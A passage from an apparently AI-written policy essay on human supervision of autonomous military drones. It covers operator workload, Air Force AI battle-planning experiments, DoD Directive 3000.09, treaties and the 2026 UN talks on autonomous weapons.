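Suppose one operator supervises six aircraft, and four of them send requests to fire within the same 60 seconds. If she needs 25 seconds to judge each request, she has 100 seconds of work. If the targets stay within reach for only a minute, she can judge two requests properly and must guess at the other two or give them up. She could instead spend 15 seconds on each and get through all four, but she would have less time to notice a civilian minibus near a target.

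The result is worse with a human on the loop. Say the software fires 30 seconds after it flags a target unless the operator stops it, and it flags all four targets at once. She finishes with one target after 25 seconds. Five seconds later the software fires at the other three, which she has barely looked at.

Aircraft on the same mission tend to meet the enemy at the same time, so their requests come in bunches, probably at the worst moment of the battle. If requests came at random, six aircraft that each averaged one an hour would have about a four-in-a-million chance of producing four or more in any given minute.

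A better autopilot makes this worse. If better software doubles the neglect time to twenty minutes, the formula allows eleven aircraft. One enemy formation could then set off eleven requests, and at 25 seconds each the operator would need more than four and a half minutes to answer them all.

Pilots who direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft will also have to fly their own fighters. It is still unclear how many drones each pilot will control. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports proposals ranging from three to eight per fighter. Eight simultaneous requests would take 200 seconds to handle.

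On 1 December 2026 Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a military simulation conference that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the sensors are connected, unless the service is careful. He said the mental load was already overwhelming operators. He gave no measurements and was also arguing for better tools, but his office is buying the unmanned jets, so he had little reason to exaggerate their problems. Flight tests have not come near the load he described, since the F-22 pilot in October's test directed only one unmanned jet.

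### Plans faster than anyone can check

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), that measured how quickly software can produce recommendations for a person to judge. For the second, held that summer, six companies and one military team had two weeks to write programs that pick the best available weapon for a target someone has already identified.

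The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), reports that the software answered in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. The software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". One program's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and a single change would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

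Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An operator who spent 25 seconds on each solution from one company would need more than 41 hours to check them all. In practice, she would see only the few the software ranked highest.

Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious than the press release. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said the machines produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the machines' plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing a sensor that did not suit the weather. Claude expected to need a person to check the plans for the foreseeable future. His account is compatible with the press release if the human staff made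 about as many mistakes.

Software outperformed people much more clearly in the third experiment, in which programs from a similarly mixed group of teams planned whole operations, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley), the Air Force's own report, says that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, of which 48 percent were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best programs' plans were viable. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output, which Breaking Defense (2026) called a stark contrast with other recent Air Force tests.

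The 97 percent figure is for the best programs. The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so staff announced its effects themselves, for example by declaring an airfield closed. The software may therefore have had little chance to repeat the kind of error Claude described in the second experiment.

These results weaken the case for having a person check plans, at least if she checks by instinct. If she is right about half the time and the software almost always is, she will often replace a good plan with a bad one. But the scores measured only whether a plan would work, not whether the attack should happen given who has just parked beside the target.

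The most useful number for judging supervision would be how often operators caught a bad plan before approving it, but neither official account gives one. Henley quotes Lt. Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force participant who was sceptical at first and came to trust the tools, though she described some of their answers as roughly 80 percent solutions. Her trust may have been justified, but an operator with automation bias would feel the same trust.

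### Simpler screens and slower answers

Cropsey's remedy was a better interface. He compared it to a phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use, and said that deciding what to shoot should be largely intuitive for the person in the fight.

The operator spends part of her 25 seconds finding the right picture, working out where the target is and checking where friendly units are. A good display can do most of that. If it cut each decision to 10 seconds, four requests would take 40 seconds instead of 100, and she could handle them within the minute. Eight requests would still take 80 seconds. She could also pass half of them to a second operator, but that would use up some of the staff that autonomy was meant to save.

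The operator spends the rest of the 25 seconds looking for a reason not to fire, and an intuitive screen may shorten that search too, which would be bad. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025) for the finding that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's advice and verify it independently, which takes time. One design, borrowed from the West Point experiment, could ask the operator what she thinks the object is before showing her the software's answer. It would be slower, and a pilot in combat would probably hate it.

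In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts also describes, users relied less on the software when it rated candidates on several factors than when it gave them a single score. Emphasising that users were responsible for the final choice did not reduce their reliance. This suggests that making an operator answer for each shot may not prevent automation bias.

### Approving targets in advance

An operator could also avoid the rush by approving attacks before it starts. In a quiet ten minutes, she could check each of four enemy aircraft on her display and approve attacks on all four. Her unmanned jets would then fire when they were in position, without sending her four requests at once. She would still have chosen every target, and she could cancel an attack if the enemy aircraft turned for home, provided the radio worked.

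She could also approve a class of targets or an area. Air-defence crews have long had this option. Aegis has a setting much like Patriot's automatic mode, in which it fires at any threat that meets set limits unless a person halts it. This makes sense against incoming missiles, because there is no time to ask for approval and few harmless things fly like a missile. But in 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that matched its criteria for a missile.

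Jules Hurst, in the Modern War Institute's collection on autonomy, argued that software which identifies objects should run unsupervised only if the likely harm from a mistake is small compared with the gain or can be reversed, or if the operator can limit the risk with control measures. A missile strike cannot be reversed, so whether advance approval is justified depends mostly on its limits, such as a small area, a short time and a narrow description of the target.

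The time limit matters most where civilians come and go. Suppose a road is empty when the operator approves attacks on any radar truck there, and civilian vehicles turn up at random, one every 20 minutes on average. The chance that none has arrived is 95 percent after one minute, 61 percent after ten and 22 percent after half an hour. Unless she keeps watching, she soon cannot assume that the road is still empty.

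A person who approves attacks in advance is still supervising weapons release as long as they have identified the particular targets and can withdraw approval when something changes. If they approve only a description and let software find targets that fit it, they are supervising where and when the weapon may operate, but not the individual shots, unless they see each target in time to stop the attack. The Air Force's weapons rule for its uncrewed jets does not rule out advance approval of the list of four aircraft.

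When an operator supervises attacks through a veto, whether she supervises a particular attack depends on how busy she is. Suppose she has approved an area and has 30 seconds to stop each attack. She supervises every shot when targets appear one at a time, but only one of four when they appear together, even though the software and rules are the same.

### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues would change the person's role from "meaningful human control" of weapons, which many people in this debate ask for, to "meaningful human command". The four researchers think the first phrase assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it.

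Their model is mission command, a way of giving orders that dates back some 150 years to the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the method, the result she wants and how much risk she accepts. Her subordinates then make the local decisions. She trusts them because they are competent at the task and share her understanding of the problem.

One argument for this approach is that commanders already supervise human pilots this way, and generals do not approve each missile. It also puts more care into planning, where the British inquiry found most of the faults. Planners had written the Tornado's return route without taking the Patriot batteries' positions into account, and nobody at a screen could have corrected that in a minute.

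However, mission command gives a person looser supervision of weapons release than approving a class of targets does. An order to keep enemy aircraft away from the tankers doesn't specify which aircraft are enemies, so the machine has to work that out. Mission command also relies on a subordinate who will notice that the order no longer fits and use her initiative. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, and for several of them they answer "yes and no".

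A good subordinate at the Patriot battery might have wondered why an Iraqi missile was arriving along the route that allied aircraft used to come home. The software could not take this into account, and the crew, who had a minute to decide and no wider picture of the airspace, did not question it.

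## What each expectation meant for law and policy

Long before the shootdown, officials had written the rules that failed the Patriot crew. Governments write such rules years ahead, so they must guess what machines will be able to do when the rules apply. The forecasts for 2025 pointed to very different rules.

A government that expects machines to choose their own targets has to decide whether to outlaw them or build them first. If it expects a person to approve every shot, it needs rules to make that approval meaningful, covering what the person must be able to judge, how engineers test the weapon, and how they protect the person's link to it. If it expects people to keep landing the aircraft, it mostly needs pilots, runways and permission to fly in the same airspace as airliners. Different offices in the United States worked on all of these problems at the same time.

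### A ban or a race

A ban is easiest to agree on before anyone has the weapon. Once an army has trained units around it, a treaty would require soldiers to give up something the other side may secretly keep. Human Rights Watch therefore called for a ban as early as 2012. Gordon Johnson's Project Alpha team also saw a need to act before others had the weapon, but wanted the United States to build it first.

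Johnson's team also wanted a single robotics office. A similar office, the Defense Airborne Reconnaissance Office, oversaw all reconnaissance aircraft, crewed and uncrewed, from 1993 to 1998 and had four new unmanned designs flight-tested. In 2001 the Office of the Secretary of Defense complained that nobody was now clearly responsible for common standards or for deciding which research to fund first.

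On 30 September 2026, 23 years after Johnson asked for a similar office, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon wants it running by October 2027, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* points to doubts in the House of Representatives.

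The plans are mostly about buying equipment faster, although the name suggests a race towards full autonomy. Hegseth spoke of bringing soldiers and engineers together so that equipment could change quickly, which he saw as the lesson of Ukraine. In July 2025 he had told the services to treat small drones as consumables, like ammunition, and to let colonels buy them. An army could do all of this with drones that people fly using video goggles.

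### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, is the most detailed public attempt to keep people responsible for weapons release. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department does not define "appropriate", but it sets some conditions.

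A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. For example, a drone sent to search a road for ten minutes may not continue for thirty. The controls must show which tasks the operator does, which the machine does, and how to switch functions off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and test it again when its software changes.

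The directive covers protection of the radio link more briefly. It lists jamming and deception among the causes of failure and requires defences against tampering and hacking. Under the 2012 edition, semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft that lost their link were also forbidden to pick targets that no authorised operator had selected. The 2023 conditions for semi-autonomous weapons omit this rule. The omission probably makes little difference, because a drone that picks new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 edition normally requires senior review of weapons with such a mode.

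None of this requires a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase does not appear in the 2012 directive. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that human judgment means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander who studies an area and launches a weapon into it has exercised judgment, even if the weapon then works alone. The operator who sent her aircraft to look for radar trucks and never saw the minibus could satisfy the directive.

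Tan notes that American diplomats defended the vagueness at the UN in 2016 by arguing that the right amount of judgment depends on the setting. That is reasonable, since a ship under attack by twenty missiles and a drone circling a town need different rules. But Human Rights Watch objects that neither edition makes clear who decides what is appropriate. In practice, the officials who review each weapon decide, and the public rarely sees their reasoning.

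### Which weapons need senior review

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before units receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sit on both panels. The research chief joins them for the first decision and the procurement chief for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

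The exemptions depend on how the military intends to use the weapon. The examples below apply the 2023 rules to a few cases.

| Weapon and intended use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An uncrewed jet ordered to attack one particular aircraft | No | An operator selected the target |
| A ship's gun firing automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | No | Supervised defence of a crewed vessel |
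| The same kind of gun defending an uncrewed vessel | No | The 2023 edition added this exemption |
| A jammer that chooses which radars to jam | No | It applies no lethal or physical force, and only to equipment |
| A loitering munition sent to find and destroy any radar in an area | Yes | It chooses its targets and is not defending anything |
| A quadcopter that searches for soldiers | Yes | The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only equipment as targets |

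A weapon in a "No" row still has to pass the ordinary tests and a legal review.

An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An uncrewed jet ordered to attack any aircraft that crosses a line is therefore an autonomous weapon, because its operator has only described the targets, not selected them.

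Tan describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to hide before the swarm arrives. The commander chose those tanks, but the software now has to identify them, and the directive does not settle whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

### What the directive does not forbid

US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The senior officials could approve even the quadcopter in the last row if its design and legal review satisfied them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 edition of the directive expressly excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, though the directive requires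 legal reviews separately.

Human Rights Watch also noticed that the 2023 edition replaced "shall", which signals a legal obligation, with "will". But the 2012 edition already used "will" for its testing rules, and the 2023 edition keeps "must" for the senior approvals.

Tan reads the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. No reports contradict this, though the Pentagon has never directly confirmed it.

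### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The directive's wording stayed the same in 2025. The pressure on it came from the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memo Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 to make the department an "AI-first" force. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth told officials in the memo to require that companies selling AI models to the military accept "any lawful use" of them.

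That order binds suppliers but does not repeal the directive. It removes an outside check on the Pentagon, because a supplier's contract could previously forbid uses that the law allows. The directive is only department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, so a weapon could violate it and still be lawful.

Anthropic, an American AI company, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth then directed the department to label the company a supply-chain risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts. The dispute shows how firmly the Pentagon objects to suppliers setting limits on autonomy, but it does not show that the Pentagon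 had approved a fully autonomous weapon.

According to NDTV, the revised US targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, so the doctrine describes a possible future.

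Trump's June memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI that respects "the chain of command and operational authorities". It does not use the phrase "human judgment", and a chain of command can authorise a machine to choose targets. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition by early December. Part of the policy may never become public, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

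A directive can also weaken in practice even if its text doesn't change. This one relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to set standards and judge results, and Liang reports that the 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after delivery, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. But only three of the ten posts in the office that teaches these tenets were filled.

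The Senate Armed Services Committee responded with a draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, that would turn the policy into law, including its senior reviews. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the weapon record how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon log failures and near misses. It would also ban autonomous systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, the danger that most worried Air Force planners in 2009. The House committee's shorter version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's text would pass Congress.

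Such records would help investigators, who in Zaporizhzhia had to rely on an unencrypted computer.

Rules about weapons may also miss the software that selects targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. Under present definitions, a program that picks thirty targets out of thousands is not a weapon if an officer approves all thirty and the missile hits its assigned target. The proposal would close that gap, but it might also cover much ordinary map and database software, and reviewers would need a way to tell which programs affect the choice of target.

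### Pilots, runways and airspace

The expectation that people would keep handling takeoff and landing led to more routine rules, which took effect sooner. An air force that expects this needs qualified pilots, launch crews beside the runway and prepared airfields near every war. It must also persuade civil regulators that a person on the ground can meet their requirements for a pilot in a cockpit.

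Aircraft in civil airspace must see other aircraft and stay clear of them. In 2000 the Federal Aviation Administration treated each flight by a military unmanned aircraft through civil airspace as a special event, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense complained that this limited the aircraft's usefulness. Its planners wanted crews to file a flight plan and take off the same day.

They hoped to achieve this by automating the pilot's job of watching for other aircraft. Every aircraft would use satellite navigation to broadcast its position within a bubble of airspace around it. When two bubbles came close, the equipment on each aircraft would steer it away, and if one set failed, the other would still prevent a collision. Crewed and unmanned aircraft would then be equally responsible for avoiding each other, and there would be little reason for separate rules.

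The scheme works only if every aircraft takes part. A small private plane without the equipment has no bubble, so somebody still has to see it. That is a good reason to keep a person responsible for each aircraft in busy civil airspace, but not over an empty desert.

American rules for small civil drones, adopted in 2016, assumed a human pilot, to the point of barring one person from flying two drones at once without special permission. The rule does not govern combat aircraft, but it shows how a sensible assumption about flying can make it harder to reduce staff. A mistake in this kind of rule mostly wastes money and time, and a government can correct it without its enemies' agreement.

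### Treaties that counted machines

Arms control was different because other countries had a say. According to a short section on treaties in the Pentagon's 2001 roadmap, anyone who wanted to arm a reconnaissance drone or build an unmanned combat aircraft first had to have the project checked against the treaties then in force. The Pentagon's planners named three treaties as examples and expected lawyers to decide case by case.

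The most awkward question was whether the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned armed Predators. The treaty prohibited American and Soviet ground-launched cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. It defined a cruise missile, roughly, as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses wings to stay in the air. A Predator takes off from the ground, has no crew and can fly well over 500 kilometres, so one carrying a missile looked much like a banned weapon.

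The United States held that the treaty did not restrict armed drones such as the Predator, because they land and can fly again. Russia complained about this reading for years. The distinction is fair for a Predator, but it would not have exempted a one-way attack drone launched from the ground at a target 800 kilometres away, which is effectively a cruise missile.

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped the number of combat aircraft each side could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. It defined combat aircraft by their weapons and did not mention a pilot, so armed drones could arguably have counted toward the cap, leaving room for fewer fighters. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, so it would have mattered for drones only if somebody built one big enough to count as a bomber.

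None of the three treaties still restrained anybody by 2025. The strategic treaty expired in 2009, the United States left the missile treaty in 2019, and Russia quit the European one in 2023, after which NATO countries suspended it. While they lasted, they dealt with things an inspector could measure or count, such as range and numbers, so a Harpy and a remotely piloted drone of the same size and range would have fallen under the same rules. Diplomats who wanted a rule about who chooses the target had to start almost from nothing.

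### What London, Beijing and Moscow mean by control

Almost every government agrees that people should control weapons. They differ on how much control is enough, and on which weapons the promise covers.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which is close to the American wording and just as open to interpretation. Britain has also declared that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. This sounds much firmer than anything in the Pentagon's directive, but British doctrine long reserved the word "autonomous" for machines able to understand a commander's higher-level intent. The Harpy cannot do that, so Britain could buy one without breaking its commitment. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and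 ministers declined.

China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it wanted a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not ask for a ban on developing them. Its working paper that year listed five features of such a weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that, and a design that people could switch off would fall outside the definition. In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. The acceptable kind may be highly autonomous so long as it remains "always under human control".

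Russia accepts the principle of human control but holds that each state should decide what form it takes. It regards the existing law of war as sufficient and opposes a new treaty. In its papers for the talks, it has defined lethal autonomous weapons as unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that work without any operator. Ordnance means munitions, so Russia could argue that this definition excludes a drone that destroys itself on impact, like the one that crashed in Zaporizhzhia.

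Each of these definitions leaves its author free to buy the weapons it is likely to want. The American definition is the broadest of the four, since it covers the Harpy and the supervised guns on ships, but the United States requires a review of the weapons it covers, whereas a treaty would prohibit them.

### Ban some, restrict the rest

Campaigners for a ban also had trouble defining an autonomous weapon. A complete ban on anything that selects and attacks targets by itself would outlaw ship defences that navies have used for decades, while a ban only on robots that think for themselves would cover no existing weapons.

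Most governments in the talks now favour an approach that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out in 2021, and many states have since proposed versions of it. A treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and would restrict the rest. The ICRC suggested confining these to targets that are military by nature, limiting how long and over what area they operate, keeping them away from civilians, and making sure a person can supervise them and switch them off.

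Under this scheme, a quadcopter that hunts soldiers would be illegal, however accurate it was, but a ship's gun that shoots down missiles would be legal. The Harpy, which attacks radars, would be legal in an empty desert, because a military radar is a military object wherever it stands. It would probably be illegal over a town, and the ICRC's wish for supervision would count against it anywhere. A drone programmed to find propane tanks would be illegal, because a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature. Target lock would mostly fall outside the scheme, because the operator has chosen the target.

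Armies at war will find the ban on targeting people the hardest part to accept, because most soldiers on a front line are on foot and a drone allowed to attack only vehicles could not be used against them. Supporters of the ban answer that software can recognise a tank much more reliably than it can tell whether a man lying on the ground is wounded, surrendering or taking aim.

### Votes in New York, consensus in Geneva

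The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Informal expert meetings began in 2014, and an official expert group followed. The members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal.

Frustrated governments turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In its First Committee, which handles disarmament, 164 states supported a first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Later resolutions received 161 votes in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. Support has barely changed, but the resolutions have asked for more. The 2023 resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, while the 2026 one, by the ICRC's account, called for states to negotiate an instrument.

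Russia voted against all three resolutions from 2023 to 2025, while China abstained. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 and against in 2025. The votes are not binding, but the American switch is clearer evidence of a change in policy than Directive 3000.09, whose text did not change.

The convention's members held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Their expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Ukraine, whose army depends on AI-guided drones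 more than almost any other, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a protocol (LB.ua, 2026).

Diplomats argued over a few words until after four in the morning on 21 November. Russia's procedural objections had already forced some formal sessions to be cancelled, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). The resulting compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

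Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair. The group had mostly discussed what an instrument might contain, and it now has instructions to write one. But the objectors gave up nothing, since any of them can still block a binding text in 2028, by which time engineers will have had two more years to improve the weapons.

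Some observers and former officers now want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Governments did this with landmines in the 1990s, when the convention had produced only partial restrictions, and in 1997 most of the world agreed on a complete ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, announced that they were leaving it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could have strict terms and still leave out the countries that build most of these weapons, although it might embarrass their customers.

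### An unwritten agreement in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi, whose countries have the most to lose from an arms race, also discussed AI directly in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe them, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

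Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but neither government has formally endorsed his version, and a later administration or a Chinese general could reasonably deny being bound by it.

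The wording would leave plenty of room for autonomous weapons even if both sides signed it. Under the Pentagon's reading of human judgment, a commander who launches a searching weapon into a chosen area is involved in the decision. China applies its own formula to the autonomous weapons it considers acceptable. The two countries had made a narrower but firmer commitment in November 2024, when both governments published accounts of Xi's meeting with President Biden in Lima affirming that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither account extended that commitment to drones.
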